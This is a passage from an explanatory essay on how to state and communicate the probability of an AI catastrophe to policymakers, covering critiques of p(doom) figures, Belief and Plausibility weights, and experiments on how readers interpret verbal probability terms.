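The expert panel's forecasts for 2050 give a 62% probability of an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% probability of one killing more than 10% of humanity. Because the probability cannot rise as the severity threshold increases, the panel's probability for an event with more than a million deaths should lie between those figures. The gap between the two thresholds is very wide and includes the disasters that governments could do most to prepare for. The institute could narrow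 it by asking about one or two thresholds in between.

A curve would also help the officials who compile the UK's National Risk Register, because they would no longer have to choose one reasonable worst case for each risk. They could show smaller and larger attacks together, and a health minister could look up the probability of an attack too large for the country's hospitals to handle.

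## The case against a single probability

A harm-exceedance curve needs a probability for every level of harm, and some critics doubt that forecasters can justify even one. They object most to single figures for human extinction, like the "more than 10%" in the CBS News headline quoted earlier. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that estimate for the next decade in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed the period to "this decade", a period less than half as long.

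People who hear such a figure may assume that Hubinger calculated it. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people encounter in everyday life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser told a client that a portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust, then admitted the number was a guess, the client would probably feel misled, even if the guess was sincere.

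### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on guesses about the probability of AI existential risk. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability owes the public an explanation of where it came from, and that the forecaster has to supply that explanation. This matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall much more heavily on some people than on others. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models.

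A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a causal model or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, an error insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to match with earlier ones. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no exact precedent but would still have resembled other failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a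 superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. They accept that political forecasting has the same problem to a lesser degree.

A good causal model can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often larger ones should occur. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Researchers have no comparable model of AI. Some have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and even if it were right, it would not show whether people would keep control of the AI.

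Forecasters must then rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money as an incentive, but few changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, they found mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

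### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that forecasting scores barely penalise people who exaggerate very small risks. Both would be problems for a minister who trusts whichever forecasters have been right most often about other things.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%, the second forecaster misstates the probability on only 1% of questions, and each error adds at most 0.01² = 0.0001 to her expected Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the penalty is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003, which is tiny compared with the variation due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the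 first forecaster would score better.

The trillion depends heavily on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough, or about 800 if all the true probabilities lay between 0 and 1%. A large tournament about rare events could therefore catch people who inflate small risks, although Narayanan and Kapoor call such inflation undetectable. Their other objection is harder to answer, because a forecaster could do very well on 800 questions about floods, coups and bank failures and still know nothing about AI.

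Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both groups then spend their time with others who agree with them. These biases are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to examine reasons for underestimation because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to prove their case.

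A less convincing argument against a single probability is that scoring rules push forecasters toward the top of their range. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 5%. A minister who wants to know the expected number of deaths needs the same mean, even though it looks high next to 0.01%.

Even an accurate number could mislead the people who receive it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

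### What they do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor reissued the essay more than two years later, when p(doom) had become far more prominent in public debate, and added a preface to clarify their position. They object to using estimates of extinction from AI in public policy, but they think quantifying forecasts is generally good. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or expect AI safety advocates to stop using probabilities. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the source of the 0.3% estimate for a catastrophe by 2030.

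In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also supported forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, because people can check them. Such forecasts are only as useful as their definitions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A minister who saw only the headline would have drawn a much broader conclusion.

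They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", rather than ignore the danger. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

### The reply from Metaculus

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, gave her personal response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay a few weeks later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that everyone who makes policy has some estimate in mind, so it is better to state it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", a word that people could understand in many ways. Hickman also asks how much they think restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates their preferred policies are meant to suit.

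Hickman also thinks probabilities are useful because people can say in advance what would change their minds. In her example, a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. Because the sceptic had given such an attack only a 1% chance, it comes as a surprise, and the sceptic's estimate rises to one in a thousand. The colleague, who had given it 80%, is less surprised and moves only to 10.2%.

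The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure of one in a million for extinction by any route. Hickman describes the sceptic's change as tenfold, which would have been consistent, but a move from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold change. The inconsistency slightly supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had moved from "negligible" to "very unlikely". Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that a set of consistent numbers may all be wrong.

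Hickman's other main example is the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. The example does not really answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for political events. Hickman argues more broadly that a government has to divide its money between well-understood risks, such as asteroids, and speculative ones. She thinks many speculative arguments about a large danger can be more useful for this than a solid argument about a very improbable danger.

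Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in their preface by limiting their objection to existential risk from AI, but they do not say what range of estimates their preferred policies should suit. A reader of the original essay pointed out a related weakness, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it. Their confidence may come from their wider view, set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are, but that view is also a judgement about a future without close precedents.

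The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hickman writes that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less than identifying the events that would come before a catastrophe. In a comment on her post, she adds that single forecasts are not a very good way to express a person's model of the world.

Another reader of the essay pointed out that forecasts of AI risk lack a clear baseline, a problem neither side resolves. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, and climate scientists can describe a future without new policies. For AI, it is unclear what doing nothing would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the technology and still give different probabilities, because one assumes much more of this ordinary safety work than the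 other.

### What the forecasts are for

The economist Tim Harford cares less about whether a p(doom) estimate is accurate than about what anyone would do with it. He lists several uses of predictions that have little to do with good decisions, including small talk, attracting attention and building a reputation. He also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

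Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a manufacturer of mainframe computers. The company's planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would buy that power as mainframes or as laptops and game consoles. Even if their forecast had been exactly right, the company would have built the wrong machines. Similarly, a minister who knew that the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 10% would not know whether to spend money on vaccines, on network security or on inspecting AI laboratories.

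*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) makes the more political objection that once experts turn a question into a calculation, people without the right training have no say in it, even if the decision will affect their lives. Recht draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls quantified risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris". He also thinks forecasts of rapid AI progress are partly statements of intent, because the companies involved are spending trillions of dollars to make them come true.

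His point about intent is useful to a regulator because a company can change its target. His point about authority seems to apply to any expert judgement. A government that replaced percentages with ratings such as "low" would depend on experts just as much, and outsiders would have less to check.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would ask experts for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) thinks that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The player can be sure that between one and four of the six sides have stars. A player who had to give a single probability of rolling a star could reasonably say one in three, because one of the three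 visible sides has a star.

Lohn calls the first figure, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the second, 4/6, its Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it will not. An expert on AI risk would divide a total weight of 1 into three parts:

- *C*, evidence for a catastrophe
- *N*, evidence against one
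- *I*, weight that the expert cannot commit either way

Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is 1 − *N*, which equals *C* + *I*.

Suppose an adviser assigns 0.05 to evidence for a catastrophe and 0.25 to evidence against it, and leaves 0.70 uncommitted. Belief in the catastrophe is then 5% and its plausibility is 75%. The minister can see from the wide gap between the two figures that the adviser knows very little.

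Lohn converts these weights into a probability with the formula *C*/(*C* + *N*), which ignores the uncommitted part. In the example, this gives 0.05/0.30, or about 17%. Splitting the uncommitted weight equally between the two outcomes would instead give 0.05 + 0.35, or 40%. The same evidence can therefore produce either figure, depending on how the adviser treats ignorance, and a minister who hears only the final percentage cannot tell which method the adviser used.

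Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Under his formula, both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05%, if the sceptics gave evidence against a catastrophe a weight of 49.95% and the concerned group gave it only 0.15%. They would then disagree about how much evidence of safety exists, and a minister could ask each group what it counted as evidence. Nobody asked the groups for these weights, so this is only one possible explanation of the gap.

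### Combining two advisers

Lohn combines two experts' answers by multiplying every part of one by every part of the other. Suppose a second adviser is more worried than the first and gives 0.20 for, 0.10 against and 0.70 uncommitted.

| Result | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a catastrophe | 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.20 | 0.185 |
| Evidence against | 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10 | 0.270 |
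| Both uncommitted | 0.70 × 0.70 | 0.490 |
| Conflict | 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 | 0.055 |

The conflict is the weight on cases in which one adviser has evidence for a catastrophe and the other has evidence against it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other weights by 1 − 0.055 so they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule treats the conflict as a sign of ignorance and adds it to the uncommitted weight. Both rules assume the advisers have independent evidence. If they have read the same reports but interpret them differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each pair of weights and rescales the results to add up to 1.

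| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 19.6% | 71.4% |
| Yager's rule | 18.5% | 73.0% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 10.4% | 83.5% |

The assumption of independence matters more here than the treatment of conflict. If both advisers gave the first adviser's answer, pooling would leave Belief at 5% and Plausibility at 75%. Dempster's rule would raise Belief to 7.4% and cut Plausibility to 57.7%, because it would treat the second answer as independent evidence. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers, so pooling is probably the safer choice.

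The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns experts who strongly disagree. Lohn accepts that the rules can produce paradoxes and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose standard example has this form. Suppose two advisers are predicting the cause of the first AI catastrophe. One puts 99% on a cyberattack and 1% on a biological attack. The other puts 99% on loss of control and 1% on a biological attack. The only outcome both allow is a biological attack, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and scales this up to 100%. The minister would be told that a biological attack is certain to be the cause, although both advisers thought it very unlikely. Under Yager's rule, a biological attack would have a Belief of 0.01% and the remaining 99.99% would be uncommitted, which describes what the minister knows much better.

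A high Plausibility can also mislead. If nobody had any evidence about a danger, its Belief would be 0% and its Plausibility 100%. Lohn expects that the high figures for AI could lead to more aggressive policy, but he doesn't test whether busy readers can tell "75% plausible" from "75% likely". He also admits that experts who give these weights are still trying to quantify the unknowable and have had less practice with weights than with probabilities.

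His practical advice does not depend on the arithmetic. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. A minister could do this now, and the answers would probably be more useful in words than as weights.

### What critics would put in the briefing

Climate scientists have also debated when a number is justified. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and criticised its authors for attaching likelihoods to weakly supported statements. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai had proposed in 2005 a ladder of ways to express uncertainty, from a full probability distribution at the top to "effective ignorance" at the bottom, so that scientists could choose the form that matched their knowledge. The six steps in the IPCC's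 2010 guidance follow a similar order.

On that approach, an adviser who cannot defend a number should explain what people know and what they do not. A briefing on the invented biological attack, which earlier had a likelihood of 2%, might then read:

> We cannot give a defensible probability that an AI-assisted biological attack will kill more than one million people before the end of 2031. In a few laboratory trials, AI helped novices with some steps. Other steps still need skilled people, and we do not know how many groups would attempt an attack. Better screening of DNA orders and faster vaccine production would help even if the danger from AI is small.

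From this, the minister can see what to fund and what to find out. It would also be hard to misquote, because it contains no percentage. But the minister could not use it to compare the attack with a flood or a power cut.

Some critics would change which event is assessed as well as how the risk is reported. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends closely examining the paths to a catastrophe and argues that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. It cites a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a path to extinction because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A minister who asked only about extinction would therefore get an answer that excluded this danger.

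Another alternative is for planners to describe several different futures, such as one in which criminals get the best cyberattack tools and another in which AI companies lose track of what their own systems are doing. They then look for measures that would help in most of these scenarios. Harford's mainframe company could have done this without knowing how likely laptops were. However, planners can still fail to imagine the future that happens.

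Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise resilience, society's ability to withstand many kinds of shock. Their *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives pandemics as its main example. In 2019, before COVID-19, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments did not pay for it, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Cybersecurity may be in a worse state, because the field has no tradition of modelling catastrophic losses. Lloyd's, the insurance market, will not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks.

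Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value calculations for biological risks, where they think the evidence is good enough, but reject them for extinction from AI. The pandemic example is a problem for both sides of the debate, because governments had well-supported numbers and a cheap, robust policy and still did very little.

### The minister still has a budget

A minister who refuses to estimate the risk must still decide how much to spend on reducing it. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A resilience programme costs $2 billion, saves $3 billion by reducing the damage from ordinary cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, and prevents 20% of the expected loss from an AI catastrophe. A halt on training more capable models costs $100 billion and prevents 90% of that expected loss. These figures are invented. The table shows the total expected cost of each policy, including the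 losses it fails to prevent.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0.1 billion | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Resilience programme | Saves $0.9 billion | $7 billion | $159 billion |
| Halt on more capable models | $100 billion | $101 billion | $120 billion |

The resilience programme is better than doing nothing at every level of risk, so the minister can fund it without an estimate. This is the strongest part of the critics' answer. Many useful measures probably share this advantage, because hospitals and power companies need protection from attackers whether or not the attackers use AI.

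The halt, by contrast, becomes the cheapest policy once the risk exceeds about 14%. A minister who funds the programme and rejects the halt is therefore acting as if the risk were below 14%, even if nobody has mentioned a number. Belief and Plausibility do not settle whether to halt, because in the earlier example they were 5% and 75%, and 14% lies between them. But they do show the minister that the choice depends on how to act under ignorance, which a single estimate of 17% would have hidden.

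Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a government needs more than a favourable calculation before it restricts people's freedom, and that those who want the restriction must justify their estimate to people who could reasonably reject it. On this view, a minister can turn down the halt because nobody has made the case for it, much as a jury can acquit someone without believing they are innocent. This is a serious argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but it does not reduce the consequences of a mistake. If the risk really were 20%, choosing the programme over the halt would cost an expected $39 billion.

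They also fear that very large harms can justify almost anything. If the catastrophe cost $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the halt would become the cheapest policy at a risk of only 0.14%. Some people regard extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future generations from existing. For them, even a one-in-a-billion chance could outweigh every other item in the budget. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. A minister can avoid the problem by capping the value of the harm, but then has to defend the cap.

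The minister could also postpone part of the decision by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to respond more readily to new evidence, and a cyberattack like the one in Hickman's example might be a suitable trigger. But the minister would have to decide how serious an attack must be to justify a halt, which depends on how much it should raise estimates of the risk.

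## Whether readers understand ratings as intended

In the budget example, a halt on training more capable models became the cheapest policy once the risk of an AI catastrophe passed about 14%. Suppose an adviser who follows the IPCC's scale tells the minister that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", meaning a probability of at most 10%. When volunteers were asked what the IPCC meant by that phrase, their median answer was 33%. A minister who read it the same way would have grounds for ordering the halt, even though the adviser meant a probability below the 14% threshold.

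### Readers of the climate scale

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment on how readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms. In it, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some of them reworded. After each sentence, they moved a slider to show the probability they thought it was meant to convey, then gave the lowest and highest values it could have meant. One group saw only the words, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

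| Term | IPCC definition | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |

When the sentence gave no range, readers' median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Of these readers, 64% put some of the terms in the wrong order, though an ordinal rating should at least convey order. Including ranges in the sentence reduced that share to 50%, and the share of answers outside the official bands from 53% to 41%.

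The results for the two low terms may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences that used them contain a double negative. In one, it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number. Writers on AI risk can easily cause the same confusion, for example by writing that it is "very unlikely that safeguards will not hold".

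Readers also interpreted a term more narrowly when the range shown with it was narrower. The gap between their own lowest and highest values was typically 23 percentage points when they saw the official range for "very likely", and 11 when they saw a range only five points wide. An author whose estimate is more precise than the standard term can therefore convey that precision by giving a narrower range.

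Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. They collected almost 11,000 valid responses, and in every sample the public's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Fordham University's news site, Fordham Now, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct answers for the most extreme terms.

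Part of the problem is the IPCC's scale. Budescu describes an attempt to build a better one from what Americans said they meant by the same words in daily life. About 40% of Australian and British readers' answers fell inside the new bands, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. However, most people use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above the IPCC's limit of 10%, so the new bands would leave even fewer words for the small probabilities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

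### Readers of the intelligence scales

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the American scale, ICD 203, on 924 members of the public, just over half from Australia. The volunteers read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Some saw the words alone, others could click a link to the official table or hover over a term to see its range, and the rest saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

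Wintle and colleagues measured how much each reader's range overlapped the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points (5 to 15) and together cover 19 (1 to 20), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

Mandel and Irwin objected that this measure gives readers lower scores for being more precise. A second reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% has understood the official 55–80% correctly but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin's 2021 re-analysis of the data instead measured how much of the reader's own range lies inside the official band, which raises the second reader's score to 100% and the first reader's to 10/14, or 71%. They also dropped illogical answers, such as a minimum above the maximum, whereas Wintle and colleagues had rearranged them.

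| How readers could see the range | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| By clicking on a link | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the term | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| In brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The more lenient measure raises every score, but the brackets still score much higher than the other formats. Only 47% of readers who had a link opened it. Those who did averaged just 44% overlap on the original measure, so making people look at a table would not solve the problem. On average, they clicked for only two of the eight sentences and had to rely on memory or instinct for the rest.

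In a further experiment, Mandel and Irwin tested NATO's scale, which defines "unlikely" as 10–40% and "likely" as 60–90%, with 1,202 online participants from Canada and the United States. Participants read an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. It included an analyst's forecast that half of them would survive, or that half would die, with the probability given as a word, a range or both. On the more lenient measure, participants' interpretations overlapped with the intended range by an average of 40% with the word alone, 72% with both and 75% with the range alone. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so adding the word to the range did not detectably improve accuracy.

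The same experiment suggests that some apparent misreadings are a way of saying "don't know". Among people who saw only a word, 37% gave a best estimate within one point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only a range and 9% of those who saw both. When the researchers excluded these people, the median answers for both words moved into the official bands. About one in ten people who saw only a word answered 50% and gave almost the same figure as their minimum and maximum, as if they could not turn the word into a number. These readers may not have misunderstood the analyst, but they still could not tell whether "unlikely" is above or below a 14% threshold.

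The next table shows the share of readers' best estimates that fell inside the official bands. As a baseline, it also shows the share that would fall inside if readers picked numbers at random between 0 and 100, which depends only on the width of the bands.

| Readers | Scale | Random answers | Range in a separate table | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public in 24 countries | IPCC | 22% | 27% | 40% |
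| 924 volunteers | ICD 203 | 20% | 64% | 82% |
| 1,202 online participants | NATO | 30% | 40% | 69% |

Readers with access to the IPCC's table did barely better than chance. The American scale does best partly because its bands match ordinary usage. Even readers who saw no definitions got 59% of answers right. The sentences and samples also differed between scales, so these results are better evidence about where to put the range than about which scale to adopt.

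These results are also relevant to risk matrices, many of which label the likelihood axis with an ordered set of words and no percentages. In the NATO experiment, some of the people who read a word-only forecast had first seen the list of terms without its percentages. Removing the percentages lowered the overlap only from 40% to 33% and made no reliable difference to people's best estimates. Percentages in a key that people have seen earlier are therefore of little use. Printing them on the axis would probably work better, although the participants were reading sentences and may use a grid differently. The experiment also gives no guidance on colours, which may affect a hurried reader more than the labels do.

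### Small probabilities

Most of the words in these experiments describe fairly ordinary probabilities, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated a 0.3% chance that the AI catastrophe it considered would occur by 2030. Readers in Wintle and colleagues' experiment could not have answered 0.3%, because the slider moved in whole percentage points.

European rules for medicine labels define "rare" as a probability of 0.01 to 0.1%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and found that patients and other laypeople took "rare" to mean 10% on average, which is 100 to 1,000 times the official figure. The averages in individual studies ranged from 7 to 21%.

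One study in the review gave a very different result. Graham and colleagues asked 262 women attending breast cancer check-ups to choose from a list of probabilities that ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, which is within the European definition. The list offered nothing above 1 in 100, so the women could only choose small numbers. Even so, the contrast suggests that people may know "rare" means something very small but fail to apply this when they have to place it on a line from 0 to 100%. A briefing could help by showing an AI risk on a scale that distinguishes between small probabilities, such as one marked 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

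Adding a word to a correct number may make readers overestimate a small risk. In 2016, Knapp, Gardner and Woolf described the risks of a cancer treatment to two groups. One group saw phrases such as "up to 1 in 10", and the other saw the same phrases with a word such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the words overestimated them much more. This is consistent with the results for brackets, where adding a number to a word helped readers, but it suggests that the number alone might sometimes have worked better.

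Low-probability words can also mislead in the opposite direction. When asked for the probability of an "improbable" event, people usually answer between 10 and 30%. Teigen, Juanchich and Riege (2013), in *Improbable outcomes*, instead asked people to complete or judge statements about improbable outcomes. In a typical task of this kind, participants see how long each of several computer batteries lasted, then fill in the number of hours a battery is "unlikely" to last. Across five studies, people most often associated the word with outcomes that had never occurred in the data.

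The same person may therefore translate "improbable" as 20% and also use it for things that do not happen. Neither meaning fits a danger with a probability of 0.5%. The second is especially unhelpful for AI. No AI catastrophe has happened, so a minister who hears that one is "improbable" may take the word to mean only that there has been none so far.

Agencies could add words for very small probabilities, but readers might not realize how small a probability those words mean. Wintle and colleagues asked people what the ICD 203 terms meant to them personally, and found that they took "almost no chance" to mean a probability higher than the official 1–5%. The researchers suggest reserving some words for intervals as narrow as 0–1%, but warn that readers may struggle to tell more than seven terms apart.

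### "Unlikely" beside "catastrophe"

Readers assign a higher number to the same probability word when the outcome is worse, a pattern called the severity effect (Weber and Hilton, 1990; Harris and Corner, 2011). "Unlikely" should therefore suggest a higher probability in a sentence about mass death than in one about a delayed train. Weber and Hilton's participants were 85 undergraduates who read about diseases and side effects, some of them life-threatening, so the effect may be larger or smaller among ministers.

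Readers sometimes have good reason to infer a higher probability than a word normally conveys. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes how a doctor who thinks a tumour is probably malignant may tactfully call it "possibly" malignant. Patients often recognise the understatement, and a minister might likewise assume that an official has softened bad news. But people also use strong language to warn of severe dangers, and a minister who suspects exaggeration will infer a lower probability. Patt and Schrag (2003), who studied the language of climate reports, speculated that the public may underestimate the probabilities those reports describe. With AI, readers have grounds for both suspicions, because developers have a commercial reason to reassure people and campaigners have a reason to alarm them.

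Probability words also imply recommendations. "Possible" directs attention to an event happening, and "doubtful" to it not happening. In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although another group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, likewise found that words convey implicit recommendations more clearly than probabilities, while numbers convey probabilities more clearly than recommendations.

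The phrase "an AI catastrophe is unlikely" can affect readers in two opposing ways. The severity of the event leads them to read "unlikely" as a higher probability, but the word also suggests that nothing needs to be done. A minister might say 25% if asked for a number and still put the briefing aside. Researchers who ask only for numbers would miss this, so they also need to ask what readers would do.

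Forecasters have their own reason to prefer words to numbers. Collins and Mandel found that when a forecaster had given an event a low probability, numbers helped the forecaster's credibility if the event happened, and words helped if it did not. An agency that gives a low probability of an AI catastrophe expects each year to pass without one, so it can look more credible by using words, even though its readers would learn more from numbers.

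### Officials and volunteers

Most of the readers in these experiments were students, patients or members of the public. Ministers and regulators may do better, because they have more practice with official reports and perhaps with numbers. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers followed ICD 203 more closely. The correlation was 0.25, so skill with numbers accounted for only about 6% of the variation between readers, and education made no detectable difference.

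Prior opinions could lead officials to misread ratings. In the climate studies, Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations of the IPCC's terms varied with people's ideology and their beliefs about climate change, although they had found no consistent pattern among the 223 volunteers in Illinois. Wintle and colleagues found no link between readers' politics and their best estimates for the intelligence sentences. AI may be closer to climate in this respect, since many ministers already have a view on whether AI needs regulation and could read "low" in whichever way supports that view.

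The evidence on professionals mostly concerns people who write assessments. Weather forecasters learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, but their interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes. Ho and colleagues collected the meanings that a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts gave to official terms, then checked the results with British analysts. They concluded that the analysts' meanings "simply do not match" those in their organisations' scales.

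From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its words, writing for example that an attack was "very unlikely (1/10)". Barnes reported that the unit's analysts resisted at first because the numbers might look like the result of a scientific calculation, but that they later got used to them and the unit paid more attention to its judgements. This is useful evidence that an agency can change its habits, but much weaker evidence about whether readers understood the ratings, because the unit had no comparison group and Barnes was describing a reform he had championed there.

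In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) ran one experiment with online participants and another in which academic researchers described the results of economics papers to government policymakers. They found that writers use language strategically when they want to persuade their readers. A regulator who receives only a verbal description of a risk from an AI company therefore has good reason to ask for the number too.

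Officials may welcome numerical probabilities. Teigen describes a well-known paradox in which people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, although the preference for numbers is weaker when the probability is itself uncertain. Among the patients and laypeople in Andreadis and colleagues' review, most people in 10 of 12 samples wanted numbers, alone or with words.

### Designing a statement readers can use

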